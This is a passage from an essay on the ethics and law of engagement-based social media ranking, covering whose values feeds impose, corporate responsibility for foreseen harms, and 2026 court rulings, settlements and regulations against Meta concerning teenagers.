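The objection is stronger against the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. They had agreed to take part in a study, but they hadn't asked to like their own party less. Someone who believes the other party threatens democracy might see the change as a harm. Stray, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this raises serious ethical questions, and reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it. That aim is reasonable, but it is the researchers' own, and when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users themselves wanted, attacks on the other side stayed in the feed.

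The ranking formula doesn't reveal whose values it reflects, because terms for "worth my time", "bridging" and "patriotic" are all predictions multiplied by weights. What happens when a user disagrees is more revealing. If she tells the platform that a post wasted her evening and her feed changes as a result, the platform is following her judgement, even if it guessed wrong at first. If a government has ordered platforms to promote patriotic posts, her opinion of those posts doesn't affect their ranking.

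Imposing values on users is sometimes legitimate, because some posts harm people who never see them. A man who enjoys threats against his neighbours may endorse them on reflection, but that is no reason to show him more. Demoting the threats protects other people, and a platform or state that does this should defend it publicly on those grounds rather than tell the man that it is helping him become who he wants to be.

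It also matters who draws up the list of values. Stray and colleagues compiled theirs from earlier lists and a workshop of about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society. Almost all the participants who gave their details were based in the United States. The researchers tried to compensate by adding feminist ethics of care and African philosophies that emphasise bonds between people. Some values on their list often conflict, such as free expression and safety. Privacy can also conflict with usefulness. A platform might be more useful if it worked out that a user was ill, but many people wouldn't want it to try.

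One response is to let users choose which values to prioritise. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and colleagues for re-ranking feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom. But the platform still has to choose the default setting, and most users will keep it. When Meta let users hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

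## Who is responsible when no one intended the harm

Since platforms can rank for things other than engagement, the effects of an engagement feed are partly a matter of choice, but it is harder to say whose. Suppose a feed keeps a fifteen-year-old awake until 2 a.m. The engineers chose a metric, a manager approved a change that raised it slightly, a model learned which videos hold his attention, and he kept watching. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it can look as if none of them is responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

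Those who contribute to the harm don't have equal control over it. A boy who stays up watching videos sees only his own feed. The company sets the recommender's objective, can measure its effects on millions of people, and can change it. The company is answerable for rewarding the videos that keep him up, even if it doesn't predict which ones will.

### Intending, foreseeing and carrying on

A company *intends* a harm if it wants the harm for its own sake or as a means to something else, for example if it wants teenagers to be tired because tired people scroll for longer. It merely *foresees* the harm if it expects lost sleep as a side effect of longer sessions. If it didn't foresee the harm but should have, it is *negligent*. Foreseen harm can be justified, as when a dentist hurts a patient to save a tooth, but someone has to be able to give the justification. A company that carries on after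 learning of a harm can no longer claim it didn't know.

Meta's internal tests in June 2019 found that Instagram recommended more children's accounts to users who already followed some. Teenagers made up 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers", meaning adults who befriend children in order to abuse them. This evidence comes from the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which ruled against Meta. Presumably nobody at Meta wanted this. The software offered people more of what they engaged with, and for some adults that was children's accounts. But Meta knew about the problem after June 2019, so leaving the recommendations unchanged from then on would have been a decision.

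According to witnesses in the case, an internal Meta report described autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like" as early as 2018. An August 2022 presentation found that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. A 2023 presentation noted that engagement terms played an especially large part in ranking for teenagers. These documents show that Meta knew of a risk, but they don't show how much of the problematic use its ranking caused.

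A company in this position owes it to its users to investigate further, since it holds most of the data, and it must not reassure them until it has done so. How much it has to change depends on how large the harm is and what would be lost by fixing it. Users lose almost nothing if Instagram stops recommending children's accounts to strangers, but many would miss personalised ranking if it were removed. Meta also had options between these two changes. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that it could ask users more often what they value and measure value over longer periods.

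Blaming companies for the harms they know about rewards them for not finding out. The privacy group EPIC notes that American states relied heavily on Meta's own research when they sued. A company that had never studied its teenage users would have been harder to sue, and Meta's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the research was a mistake. The solution is to make companies responsible for looking for harms, as the law already does with drug makers. That would also partly meet Brey's demand that people know in advance who will answer for a technology's harms.

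### What courts and regulators have decided

| Decision in 2026 | Main subject | Effect on how posts are ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, March | Interface and ranking, treated as one design | None |
| New Mexico verdict, March | Deception | None |
| New Mexico order, August | Interface, and contact between adults and children | None |
| Settlement with 47 states, August | Mostly interface | Teenagers can choose a chronological feed |
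| European Commission finding, July | Addictive design | None yet |
| California ruling on SB 976, August | Ranking | Personalisation off by default for minors |

A Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction and awarded $6 million on 25 March (Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*, 2026). Her lawyers sued over the products' design because Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations all counted as design, so we can't tell from the verdict whether ranking alone would have harmed her. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

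New Mexico brought two kinds of claim against Meta. The first was that the company had misled people about the risks of its platforms. The judge told jurors to count the New Mexicans under 18 who had used a platform because they weren't properly informed, or who wouldn't have used it if they had been. They found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. To prove deception, the state has to show that what Meta told the public didn't match the risks, but it doesn't have to show that anyone meant the feed to hurt people.

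The second claim was *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as polluting a river so that nobody can fish in it. New Mexico's statute requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, while the older common-law version doesn't, and neither requires that the defendant wanted the harm. Meta compared itself to a factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but not to stop producing. Judge Bryan Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it to rule against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

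A judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a fifteen-year plan, but the judge cut it to five years and reduced the sum because other companies share the blame. Meta must also limit New Mexicans under 18 to 90 hours of use a month, or about three hours a day, and hide like counts on their accounts by default (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal.

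The order does not restrict infinite scroll or autoplay. Biedscheid wrote that features used across the industry are a matter for legislators or the executive, that restricting them at one company could damage it unreasonably, and that doing so might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also refused to order Meta to redesign its ranking. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026) quotes the one-sentence paragraph that grants no relief concerning "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". The order does forbid Meta from recommending children's accounts to adults who have no connection to them, which changes the accounts Instagram suggests but not how it ranks posts.

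The comparison with a factory is strained here, because a judge who finds that a factory's chimney is poisoning a town would normally order the factory to emit less. Biedscheid found that Meta's practice of optimising for engagement was harming children, but he ordered the company to pay for treatment and to limit children's exposure. He worried about singling out one company, which is reasonable, since teenagers could move to TikTok. As a result, the most detailed judicial findings against engagement ranking did not change how Meta ranks posts.

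In October 2026, a jury in a separate New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about privacy (Global News, *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers*). That verdict has no bearing on whether feeds steer people.

### The settlement with 47 states

Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August, ending a trial in Oakland, California, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). The company admitted no wrongdoing. Some reports put the settlement total at $18 billion because they included a separate agreement with Texas, which AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also covers.

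The 47-state agreement is worth $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. If Meta's rivals accept similar restrictions and payments, Meta will pay the higher amount, block teenagers for longer at night and tighten their daily limit (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta (2026) has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that these will be truly effective only if its competitors use them too. The company has an obvious interest in arguing this, but the New Mexico judge had the same concern.

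Most of the terms concern the interface. EPIC lists a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can raise, a default block on overnight use, silent notifications during school hours, and hidden like counts. Infinite scroll will remain, but teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and switch to a chronological feed, and parents will be able to make either setting the default.

Of these terms, only the chronological feed directly affects ranking, and probably few teenagers will choose it because people rarely change their settings. The time limits are likely to matter more. They resemble the limits that reduced phone use in the self-control experiment, except that those users set their own.

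An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, although the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the public still won't learn what the company knows about its feeds.

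Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal school-district test case in May, and the next should reach trial in January 2027, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026).

### Europe and California

In July the European Commission said that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram violates the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms (Moon, 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). The word "illegal" in the title may be too strong, because the finding may not be final. Under the Act, the Commission first sends a company preliminary findings, to which the company can reply. Only a later decision of non-compliance can lead to a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

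The Act treats unintended harm differently from the American cases by requiring very large platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including those from recommender systems, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. A platform can therefore break the law by failing to assess these risks, even if nobody can yet prove that it injured a particular user. This gives platforms less reason to remain ignorant of the harm they cause, although they still carry out their own assessments.

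California's SB 976 deals with ranking more directly than any of the other measures. It bars platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds", defined as personalised streams based on a user's past behaviour, unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked for a preliminary injunction to block key parts of the law while their challenge continued. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August. He held that the companies were unlikely to win on free-speech grounds, but he did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

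The law targets personalisation rather than engagement. It would restrict a feed that used a teenager's past behaviour to predict which posts she would later say were worth her time, but would apparently allow one that showed every teenager the same selection of the day's most infuriating posts.

### Is ranking a form of speech?

Platforms argue that choosing what to show people is an editorial decision. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that content moderation is protected expression. Davila distinguished moderation from personalisation. He reasoned that a company makes a value judgement when it bans posts encouraging self-harm, but that when it shows a user cat videos, it has only predicted that the user will watch them. He called a feed based on such predictions "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

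Evidence from Twitter suggests that a feed is an inaccurate mirror of what users want, since Twitter's ranking selected political tweets that users said they wanted less. The mirror metaphor could also help platforms in other cases, because it is harder to blame a company for what users see if its feed only reflects what they want. If value judgements count as expression but predictions don't, a platform that ranked posts by compassion or curiosity would have a better claim to constitutional protection than one that maximised watch time.

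In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court also ruled against a platform, but for the opposite reason. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "blackout challenge". The court held that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect the company, because it covers only what other people post. Higher courts may have to decide whether ranking is a platform's speech. Platforms want it to count as speech under the First Amendment without losing Section 230's protection.

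The free-speech objection also applies to lawsuits over design. Mike Masnick, writing for Techdirt, imagines an Instagram with the same scroll, autoplay and recommendations, where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would be addicted to it, and concludes that the harm comes from the content and that suing over "design" is a way around Section 230. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory". Because every forum sorts its posts somehow, Masnick fears that small sites will face lawsuits they can't afford to fight.

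The paint-drying example shows that design does no harm without content that people want to watch, but design may still add to the harm when they do want to watch. Similarly, a slot machine that never paid out wouldn't addict anyone, but when machines do pay out, the timing affects how addictive they are. A court can examine autoplay or a notification sent at two in the morning without judging any particular post.

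Ranking is hard to regulate without threatening free speech, because it consists of choosing content. A rule against ranking children's feeds by predicted watch time is much less threatening than a rule that platforms must demote angry posts, because it applies regardless of what a post says and doesn't make the state a judge of speech. It may still prevent people from finding posts they would value.

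Whether a court or a legislature makes the rule also matters. Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, objects to states using public-nuisance law to have judges impose design changes on services that carry speech. A legislature can at least hear from several companies and their users, and apply one rule to all of them. Biedscheid seems to have agreed in part, given how much he left to legislators.

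### Uncertain causes

Meta's expert witnesses in New Mexico said that studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Judge Biedscheid of the state's First Judicial District Court found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. Under the state's jury instruction on causation, which he used as a guide, a cause need not be the only explanation and can combine with others. He also applied the "eggshell" rule, under which someone who injures an unusually fragile person is liable for the full injury. Under that rule, a company that made things worse for New Mexico's teenagers isn't excused because poverty and violence may have made them more vulnerable.

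These legal rules are sensible, but they don't strengthen the scientific evidence. The state's expert Zachary Ward estimated that 21% of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern wouldn't have had it without social media. He used published studies and a 2023 state survey, adjusting for other factors the survey recorded. Non-experimental methods gave unreliable results when researchers checked them against the 2020 deactivation trial. Ward's figure also covers all social media, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Meta's ranking. The judge added that even without such percentages, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were a highly probable result of Meta's practices. The judge inferred this from how the product works, and a reasonable person could find it less than certain.

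Evidence about single features is weaker still. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is the combination of features that affects children. If she is right, a company could successfully defend each feature separately even though the product as a whole does harm. A court that considers the whole design avoids this problem, but can't say which part the company should change.

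Uncertainty counts in a company's favour when a court decides how much the company should pay for past harm. But it is a poor excuse for not investigating, particularly if the company holds the data that would settle the question.

### Parents and users

Parents decide whether a child has a phone, and some would rather make that decision than leave it to a court. The settlement gives parents a large role. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the role is too large and that companies should make products safe from the start. An Albuquerque mother told the Associated Press that social media causes major arguments with her 13-year-old, who thinks she is too strict. She still thought teaching children about the dangers was the best approach. A default limit would at least spare her from having to impose one herself.

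Personal responsibility is a stronger argument when the users are adults. Larry Magid, a safety campaigner who sits on two of Meta's advisory councils, switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back (Sataua, 2026, *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*). He had tried both feeds and could say what he gained from the ranked one, so it would be odd to claim that Meta wronged him by offering it.

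Blaming a user doesn't make the company less to blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity. If a driver speeds and crashes in a car whose maker knew the brakes were faulty, both are at fault. Likewise, a man who stays up scrolling can be responsible for his bad night, while the company is responsible for tuning his feed in a way that made stopping harder, if it knew it did so.

American law has barely begun to deal with his case. The Los Angeles verdict, the New Mexico order, the settlement and SB 976 all concern people who were under 18 when they used the platforms, so none of them would help the woman who meant to watch TikTok for twenty minutes and was still watching at eleven.
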